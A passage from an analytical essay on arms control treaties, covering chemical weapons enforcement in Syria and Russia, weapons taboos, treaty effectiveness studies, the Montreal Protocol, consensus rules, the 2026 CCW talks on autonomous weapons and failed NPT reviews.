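The word "declared" matters because of Syria. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 people, according to the United States. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which other countries destroyed. But chemical attacks continued, and international investigators found that Syrian government forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. Chlorine is on none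 of the convention's lists because it has so many ordinary uses, so possessing it breaks the treaty only if the holder means to use it as a weapon.

Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the UN's part in these investigations. The convention's members then voted to let the OPCW name culprits itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step changed the government's behaviour. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began helping the OPCW find what remained of the weapons. In a statement to a UN committee, the United States (2025) called this a welcome shift.

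Russia poses a harder problem because it is a great power. The OPCW has reported three times that munitions from the front in Ukraine contained riot control agents, which are legal for policing but banned as a method of warfare. It did not identify who had fired them. The United States and other governments have concluded that Russia has repeatedly used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia accuses Ukraine of using poisons and has asked the OPCW to send experts to help investigate, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

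Other members have imposed a small penalty on Russia by keeping it off the Executive Council. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat, with only 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Russia's accusations against Ukraine also suggest that some stigma survives, because a government that thought gas was acceptable would have less reason to accuse its enemy of using it.

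### Why only one ban got inspectors

The bans on biological and chemical weapons were originally one project. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because they looked easier to give up. Armies considered them slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so President Richard Nixon could renounce germ warfare without waiting for a treaty. Governments that expected to lose little if others cheated saw less need for inspectors. Chemical weapons had killed soldiers in the First World War and again when Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s, so states that gave them up wanted proof that their enemies had done the same.

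Chemical weapons are also easier to find than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of them, and inspectors can trace the ingredients a factory buys to make that much. A biological programme can start with a vial and grow what it needs in equipment that also makes vaccines or beer. The state can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive and start again later. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in their "dead zone" partly for this reason.

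Chemical and drug companies took different sides on inspections. American chemical companies helped design the inspections and let negotiators rehearse them in their factories. They wanted to distance their business from poison gas, and later to avoid the convention's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside it. Drug companies lobbied against routine visits under the biological protocol because they feared that inspectors would take valuable strains or production methods.

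Timing also helped. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its soil in 1972 but was willing to by 1987, and the end of the Cold War made its huge stocks of gas seem more of a burden than an asset. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush removed another obstacle by giving up the American claim to a right to retaliate with gas.

All these differences favoured the chemical ban, so we cannot tell from two cases how much each one mattered. But the failed protocol suggests that good timing was not enough without industry's support and something inspectors could measure. Negotiators worked on it from 1995, when relations between the great powers were still fairly good and they had the chemical ban as a model.

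### Taboo or military value

Scholars disagree about how much stigma discourages the use of a weapon. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that revulsion against gas has an independent effect. Bombs, shells and fire have killed far more people, often just as painfully, without becoming taboo. Price traces the difference to the Hague declaration of 1899, which condemned gas shells before any army had used them in a major war. From then on, gas was a separate category, and anyone who used it had to explain why.

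Nina Tannenwald makes a similar case in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because the United States also refrained from using them against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam. Officials felt the taboo even when they disliked it. According to the record of a White House meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the taboo would have to be destroyed.

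Sceptics think states ban weapons they no longer need. On this view, Nixon renounced germ weapons because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and the Soviet Union secretly kept them because its leaders still saw a use for them. There were also practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, including a shortage of suitable targets and the danger of drawing in China or the Soviet Union. Scharre and Lamberth also give military value the most weight, but they think it is too simple to conclude that states can never ban a useful weapon.

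The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germ weapons shortly before a series of major wars, which tested whether the ban would hold. It had no inspectors and let states keep stockpiles, so restraint had to come from law, stigma, fear or lack of interest. The table compares four cases.

| Attacker and target | Had the attacker ratified? | Could the target reply with gas? | Gas in battle |
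| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Heavy use |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | No | No | Repeated use |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | None |
| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | No | Barely, by the end | None |

Ratification made no visible difference, since Italy used gas after ratifying and the United States refrained even though it had not ratified. Fear of retaliation explains the first three cases. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gassing Germany, and wrote that "it is absurd to consider morality on this topic". They advised against it because Germany could retaliate with gas and because gas would not win the war. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies knew nothing about, but its experts wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too. Moral objections cannot explain German restraint either, since the same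 government murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

The American case fits the taboo argument better. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first, and he kept that promise even when planners suggested using gas against Japanese island garrisons. Until May 1945, however, a gas attack in the Pacific might also have provoked Germany to use gas, so fear of retaliation may also explain his restraint.

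Price answers the sceptics well by arguing that stigma can lower a weapon's military value. Many officers between the wars disliked gas and expected never to use it first, so armies did little to prepare for a gas offensive. When war came, switching to gas would have been slow and awkward. If so, the explanation that gas was useless and the explanation that it was taboo are partly the same. But stigma did not protect Ethiopians or Chinese, or Syrian civilians from their own government. It seems to work best when added to other reasons for restraint.

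### The nuclear ban treaty

The nuclear taboo covers only the use of nuclear weapons, which nine states still possess. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is meant to extend the taboo to possession. It forbids its parties to develop, test, own, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. At the UN, 122 states voted to adopt it in July 2017. By September 2026 it had 75 parties and another 25 signatories, according to the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026). No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

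A nuclear power could destroy its weapons before joining and then let inspectors confirm this, or it could join at once with a timetable for destroying them. The treaty leaves the choice of inspectors for later, and its members are still discussing who they would be and what technology they would use. Both questions were settled in the chemical weapons ban by the time states signed it.

Supporters hope the treaty will change what people consider acceptable, and that governments will follow. They point to the 1997 landmine treaty, which influenced some armies whose governments never signed it. Some banks and pension funds already refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. The treaty also obliges its parties to help victims of nuclear use and testing. At its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties agreed to set up an international mechanism for this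 help but did not settle its long-term funding, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

On the day of the 2017 vote, Britain, France and the United States announced that they "do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years, and that the treaty did not address the threats that made deterrence necessary. Critics add that shaming works only where voters and journalists can pressure a government, so it might disarm democracies and leave Russia, China and North Korea armed. Some also fear that the treaty will draw support away from the NPT. Supporters answer that it helps fulfil the NPT's promise of disarmament, and that a single mistake could end a peace that depends on deterrence.

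The danger of one-sided disarmament is so far hypothetical, because no nuclear-armed democracy has come close to joining the nuclear ban treaty. There is also little to suggest that stigma will spread to the nuclear powers. The comparison with landmines is weak, since an army can replace mines more easily than a government can replace the weapon it believes prevents invasion. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the conference's declaration, which called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" but also expressed alarm that states were relying on it more and modernising their arsenals.

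## How well treaties have worked

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes compliance, which means that a state's behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule changed the behaviour. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty comply perfectly because none of them owns a nuclear weapon, but the treaty has not removed any warheads. A decline in treaty-making matters only if treaties have been effective.

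### The selection problem

States choose which treaties to join, and those most eager to join are often the ones that would have complied anyway. In an invented example, 80 of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and 20 do, and 10 of those 20 would build it if there were no treaty. Treaty A attracts only the 80 uninterested states. Treaty B also attracts 10 of the interested ones. Five of those 10 would have built the weapon without the treaty, but only one does after joining.

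| | No treaty | Treaty A | Treaty B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | – | 80 | 90 |
| Members that comply | – | 100% | 98.9% |
| Non-members that build the weapon | – | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| All states that build the weapon | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Treaty A has the better compliance record but achieved nothing, while Treaty B stopped four states from arming despite having one violator. Comparing members with non-members can also mislead. Half of the states outside Treaty A build the weapon and no member does, which makes the treaty look very effective. A fair test compares states with the same interest in the weapon. One in ten interested members of Treaty B builds it, compared with five in ten interested non-members, and that difference is the treaty's true effect. This test is impossible for Treaty A because no interested state joined.

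A treaty can also look less effective than it is because of which states join it. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* points out that some governments ratify with no intention of complying, perhaps to join an international organisation or to avoid criticism. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the ban on such weapons. If many members never meant to comply, a treaty may appear useless even though it restrained the others.

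### Shallow and deep agreements

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) used the selection problem to criticise what they called the managerial school. Its members, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had observed that states mostly keep their treaties although nobody punishes violations. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation and technical help over sanctions.

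Downs and colleagues argued that high compliance with treaties does not show that enforcement is unnecessary, because states may simply choose treaties that demand little of them. They proposed judging treaties by their depth, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

In one model, two states charge each other tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A cut of 5% holds if a cheater faces two rounds of retaliation. Even if retaliation never ended, the states could sustain a cut of at most about 37%.

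By this measure, much Cold War arms control was shallow. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, which never took effect, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The INF Treaty and START I went much deeper, and START I cut warheads by about 40%. Neither set penalties for violations. Downs and colleagues hesitated to count these treaties against their argument because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. That is a fair point about START I, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less convincing for the INF Treaty, signed four years before.

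Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty as their example of a deep treaty with poor compliance. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20% heavier than announced. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the US Navy relied on a clause allowing 3,000 tons of extra protection. This is the kind of ambiguity the managerial school had in mind. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in November 1937, after the limits had lapsed. The ship was nearly twice the old limit for a battleship, which is better evidence that the treaty had been holding Japan back than that Japan had violated it.

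The managerial school answers the charge of shallowness by arguing that governments work out what they want partly by negotiating, so a treaty that matches their interests when they sign it may have helped shape those interests. Its members add that sanctions are costly, that usually only strong states can impose them, and that retaliation can harm parties that kept the rules.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. New rules in 1978 required separate tanks for ballast water, and almost every owner installed them despite the expense. The managerial school credits better transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate,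 and that detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because ports could not have detained ships for a breach they couldn't prove.

States can enforce an arms control treaty by threatening to rearm if they detect cheating. Downs and colleagues count any retaliation as enforcement, whether or not the treaty mentions it. The threat is strongest between two evenly matched states and much weaker in a treaty with many members, where no single state may feel responsible for responding.

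### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the case for crediting the NPT. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But Kennedy's fear may have been exaggerated, and most members may resemble the 80 uninterested states in the example.

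Statistical studies have not settled the matter. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tabulated 13 of them, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the results as varied. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to correct for selection. They used records of which countries sought nuclear weapons in which years, and a method that Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, had developed for this problem. It works in four steps:

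1. Estimate each country's general attitude to treaties from the ones it has joined, much as analysts place legislators on a scale by their votes.
2. Use that attitude, along with other characteristics, to estimate how likely the country was to join the NPT.
3. Match members with non-members that were about equally likely to join.
4. Compare how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held when they varied the analysis. They suggest that the treaty makes cheating riskier by giving governments better information about one another, and that it strengthens domestic opponents of nuclear weapons.

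Matching similar countries gives better evidence than simply comparing members with non-members, but it can account only for what it measures. A government's general attitude to treaties may be a poor guide to its secret plans for a bomb. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after dismantling its nuclear weapons, and Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s after turning away from their military programmes. The treaty may have helped these decisions last without having caused them.

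There are also few cases to compare. Only about 20 countries have ever seriously sought nuclear weapons, and almost every state is now a party to the treaty. Of the four UN members that never joined, India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan has existed only since 2011. Most of the useful comparisons therefore come from the treaty's early decades.

Comparing members with non-members could also understate the NPT's benefit, because it misses any effect that both groups share. The treaty may restrain countries outside it, since suppliers refuse to sell to them and their neighbours' membership gives them less reason to arm. The direction of Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of how many bombs the treaty has prevented.

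### A review of 224 studies

The broadest assessment of treaties, however, concluded that they have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 quantitative studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

In a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give the results by field:

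| Field | Pooled result |
| --- | --- |
| Trade and finance | Consistent intended effects |
| Environment | No measurable effect |
| Human rights | No measurable effect |
| Humanitarian crises | No measurable effect |
| Maritime issues | No measurable effect |
| Security | No measurable effect |

Of the four design features examined, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body, showed any promise outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Downs and colleagues had similarly suggested that a small group of committed states might agree on deeper obligations than a large one.

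The review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the INF Treaty, New START and the other agreements between Washington and Moscow, which include some of the deepest cuts in the history of arms control. Poirier and Hoffman give a single result for security and name no arms control treaty, so applying their conclusion to weapons would be a guess.

The headline finding is also hard to interpret, because "no measurable effect" can mean that a treaty failed or that nobody has studied it well enough, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A tiny effect in a huge dataset can produce the same Z-statistic as a large effect in a small one, so the pooled figures measure how clearly researchers detected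 an effect but not how big it was.

Selection may explain some of the other results. Treaties appeared to have larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself changes how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course.

Verification may still be useful in arms control despite the result on transparency. A state caught with undeclared missiles may face an arms race, whereas one that files a poor human rights report usually faces little more than criticism. A study that counts only the penalties written into a treaty would therefore miss most of the enforcement in arms control.

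### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful treaty outside arms control is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. The first version of the treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 2000.

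Several features helped:

- **Trade measures.** Parties banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country could not profit by remaining a non-member and supplying everyone else.
- **Funding.** Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed on a Multilateral Fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties approved another $695 million for the fund in 2026, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).
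- **Substitutes.** Chemical companies developed other coolants, and the treaty guaranteed them a market.
- **Easy tightening.** The parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The change binds everyone without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

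The parties used these procedures to turn the original cut into a complete phase-out of CFCs. The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

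Under the Montreal Protocol, the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since around 2000, measured against the level before the ozone hole appeared (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). If current policies continue, the WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

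A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, because weather affects its size. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. The American agency NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, and a NASA scientist quoted by NOAA estimated that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

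Sceptics at first doubted that the Montreal Protocol deserved credit for the cuts in CFCs. Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the early cuts came before ratification, and cited economists who thought polluters had been ready to make them anyway. This criticism is reasonable for the first version of the treaty, but harder to apply to the later phase-outs, which went much further and included countries that joined only after others offered money. The treaty still has gaps. Factories emit more of the chemicals they use as raw materials than scientists had expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

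### What weapons treaties lack

Weapons treaties have some of the same tools in weaker forms. Nuclear and chemical export rules also penalise outsiders, but a great power with its own mines and factories does not need foreign suppliers. The United States spent billions of dollars helping former Soviet states dismantle weapons, but no weapons treaty has a permanent fund like Montreal's. Most weapons treaties are also hard to update without a new round of ratifications. The chemical weapons ban is an exception. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019, after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

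A bigger problem is that nuclear weapons have few substitutes, whereas a new coolant keeps food as cold as the old one did. An ally's promise of protection has been enough for countries such as Germany and Japan, but Russia or China could hardly rely on one.

Compliance is also easier to check for ozone than for nuclear weapons. In 2018, scientists discovered that someone was making CFC-11, a banned gas. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. They did this by sampling air, without entering a factory or learning a military secret. The same method would not find a hidden stock of warheads, which gives off nothing that a distant station can measure.

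The harm from cheating also differs. An illegal CFC plant does a little damage to everyone and gives its owner no power over its neighbours, so the other parties have years to respond. A few secret nuclear weapons could change the outcome of a war, so a treaty on them has to deter even small violations.

For catastrophic technologies, the evidence best supports using treaties to restrain states that are undecided, or that would give up a weapon if their rivals did too. It gives little reason to expect a treaty alone to stop a determined government. Restraining the other states can still be very valuable. But if one state or laboratory could use a weapon to kill millions, a treaty also needs a way to detect and stop the rare violator, even if most states comply.

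## How adoption rules let a few states block a treaty

States that object to a treaty can block it at four points while it is being made. The rules at each point determine how many objecting states are needed to block it.

| Point | Strictest common rule | Example of a block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate to negotiate | Consensus | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
| Adoption of the text | Consensus | Test-ban treaty, 1996 |
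| Ratification | Two-thirds of the US Senate | Test-ban treaty, 1999 |
| Entry into force | Ratification by every state on a list | Test-ban treaty, since 1996 |

### The arithmetic of consensus

Under a consensus rule, a state can stay silent about a text it dislikes, but a single objection is enough to stop the text.

Suppose 128 states are considering a proposal, and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. For that chance to reach 90%, each state would have to be 99.92% likely to accept. Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal would need 86 votes, and would almost certainly pass even if each state were only 80% likely to support it.

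Real states do not decide independently. Allies coordinate, small states follow their neighbours, and few governments like to object alone. If all 128 always made the same choice, the chance of agreement would be 99%. Doubts also tend to be concentrated in a few states. If 126 states were certain to accept and the other two each had a 53% chance of doing so, the chance of agreement would again be about 28%. The size of the forum therefore matters less than whether some member has a strong reason to refuse. Negotiators can also weaken a text until nobody objects, so the rule often produces a weak agreement instead of none.

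Great powers defend the rule by arguing that an arms treaty is worth little without them. Some of their allies agree. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons will be effective only if every state concerned takes part, including those with the most advanced technology, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

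A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, however, so a great power can avoid being bound without a veto. The veto protects it from a treaty that other states make without it, which could stigmatise its weapons or make its allies reluctant to join operations that use them. The veto also gives the great power a say over the wording, even if it never intends to ratify.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

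Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed these weapons since 2014, and they have long decided everything by consensus. At their review conference in December 2021, they could not agree to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers for obstructing a majority that wanted a treaty.

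In 2023 the parties found wording that both sides could accept. They asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts could draft rules without first settling whether those rules would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations.

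The United States and Russia did not, and Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats feared the group would end without a result. It did adopt a report on 4 September, after the two countries secured changes. The agreed elements call for human command, limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. Under these elements, people always remain responsible for an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the elements mostly restated existing law. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but was left out of the final text.

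Next, the parties had to settle a negotiating mandate at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested two years. The United States wanted voluntary guidelines and five years to write them.

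| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of unspecified nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that states can update voluntary rules as technology changes and apply them without waiting for ratification. But it had asked for three years to produce a first version, which weakens its argument about speed. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia maintained that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments wrote those laws for human decisions, not automated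 ones.

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes by majority, called on the CCW's parties to begin negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The resolution asked only for "an instrument", so the 163 votes overstate support for a binding one. At the review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

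The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over whether observers could speak (as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported). Russia had been expected to try to silence the European Union, which attends as an observer, and it blocked the agenda. The parties never did adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate then shrank behind closed doors:

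1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood.
4. During the night, supporters of a treaty settled for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
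5. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the draft left the instrument's legal force open but kept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the official record omits the objectors' names. But the adopted text matches the last step of this account, and the Russian and American positions were public.

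The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞, which used the final document posted by the UN, the instrument is to set out how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement those laws. The experts will also consider whether the laws need developing. They must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, and report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028.

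Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. There has been some progress, since the experts will now write an instrument rather than only its elements. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes a campaigner who called the deal a "nothing burger". A state that objects will have at least two more chances to block a binding protocol, first when the experts adopt their report and again when the parties decide what to do with it.

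The CCW has produced no new protocol for 23 years, but some critics go too far in dismissing it. Three of its five protocols date from 1980 and cover undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons. A fourth banned blinding lasers in 1995. The parties then tightened the mine rules in 1996 and adopted a fifth protocol in 2003, which requires states to help clear unexploded munitions after a war. These last two agreements contradict a reader's comment under Løvold's article, which claims that the convention has achieved nothing of substance since 1995.

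States have also blocked proposals from great powers. In 2011 the United States promoted a protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it, mostly because they had already agreed a full ban elsewhere and feared that a weaker rule would legitimise newer ones.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states. It negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and most of the test-ban treaty, but has not completed a treaty since 1996. Its members need consensus even for their yearly programme of work, so one state can prevent talks from starting.

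The main treaty blocked this way is a proposed ban on making fissile material for weapons. The members agreed on a mandate for it in 1995 and held a few weeks of talks in 1998. China and Russia then wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In 2009 the members adopted a programme of work that included the ban, but Pakistan blocked the decisions needed to carry it out, arguing that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stocks. Pakistan has a real security interest here and probably would not join a treaty negotiated over its objection. A majority vote would have produced a text sooner, but that text might not have stopped production in the countries where it was still under way.

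States have sometimes rescued a treaty by taking the finished text to another forum. In August 1996 India blocked the test-ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament. It objected that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by a fixed date, and that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the following month by 158 votes to 3. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

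In both cases negotiators had a complete text, and the United States voted for it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have neither advantage. They could ask the Assembly to start negotiations, but they would have to write most of the treaty there.

### Three failed reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By custom, the parties to the NPT adopt the final document of each review conference by consensus. They have failed to agree on one at the last three conferences.

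| Year | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | The United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | Iran and the United States could not agree on a paragraph about Iran |

The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and complained that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks.

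The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to try to reach agreement. The cuts included references to North Korea's weapons and to safety at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United States also tried to remove the draft's support for the test-ban treaty, but failed because most other states defended it.

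Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that a president can formally put a draft to the conference, which forces any objector to block it in public. Viet chose not to. He told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus and had not put the document forward, so nobody had blocked consensus. This preserved his neutrality but let every delegation avoid formal responsibility for the failure, although the United States still blamed Iran.

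The failure changed very little legally. The NPT has no expiry date, and its 191 parties keep the same duties whether or not they adopt a final document. The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, the safeguards and the promise to negotiate on disarmament all continue. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, made this point after the conference closed, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

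The parties lost the new commitments in the draft. One would have set aside time at the next review, in 2031, to discuss the nuclear powers' reports on their own conduct. Elbahtimy thinks the failure did more damage than that, because a treaty's strength depends on its members' political support as well as its text. Viet had warned before the conference that the NPT might lose its credibility if another review failed.

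The treaty has survived failed reviews before. The parties ended their 1980, 1990 and 2005 reviews without an agreed final document, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely despite failing to agree on a review of its record. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Still, three failures in a row are new. A better test of the treaty's health is whether states keep accepting inspectors and forgoing the bomb, and by that test Iran's refusal to give inspectors the access they want is more worrying than the lack of a final document.

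### The United States Senate

A government that has signed a treaty may still be unable to ratify it. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are present.

The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. The treaty would have lost even under a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule did not decide the outcome. Opponents argued that the United States could not detect very small tests by other countries, and might need to test its own warheads to keep them reliable.

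The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, six more than it needed. To win over Republicans, President Barack Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. Earlier arms treaties had passed by wider margins, with votes of 93 to 5 for the INF Treaty, 93 to 6 for START I and 95 to 0 for the Moscow Treaty of 2002. The Moscow Treaty, however, had no verification measures of its own and required little that the Bush administration did not already plan to do.

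The rule's main effect may be on treaties that never reach a vote. In an article from December 2018, the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway compared three presidents:

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate |
| --- | --- |
| George W. Bush, eight years | Well over 100 |
| Barack Obama, eight years | 38 |
| Donald Trump, first two years | 1 |

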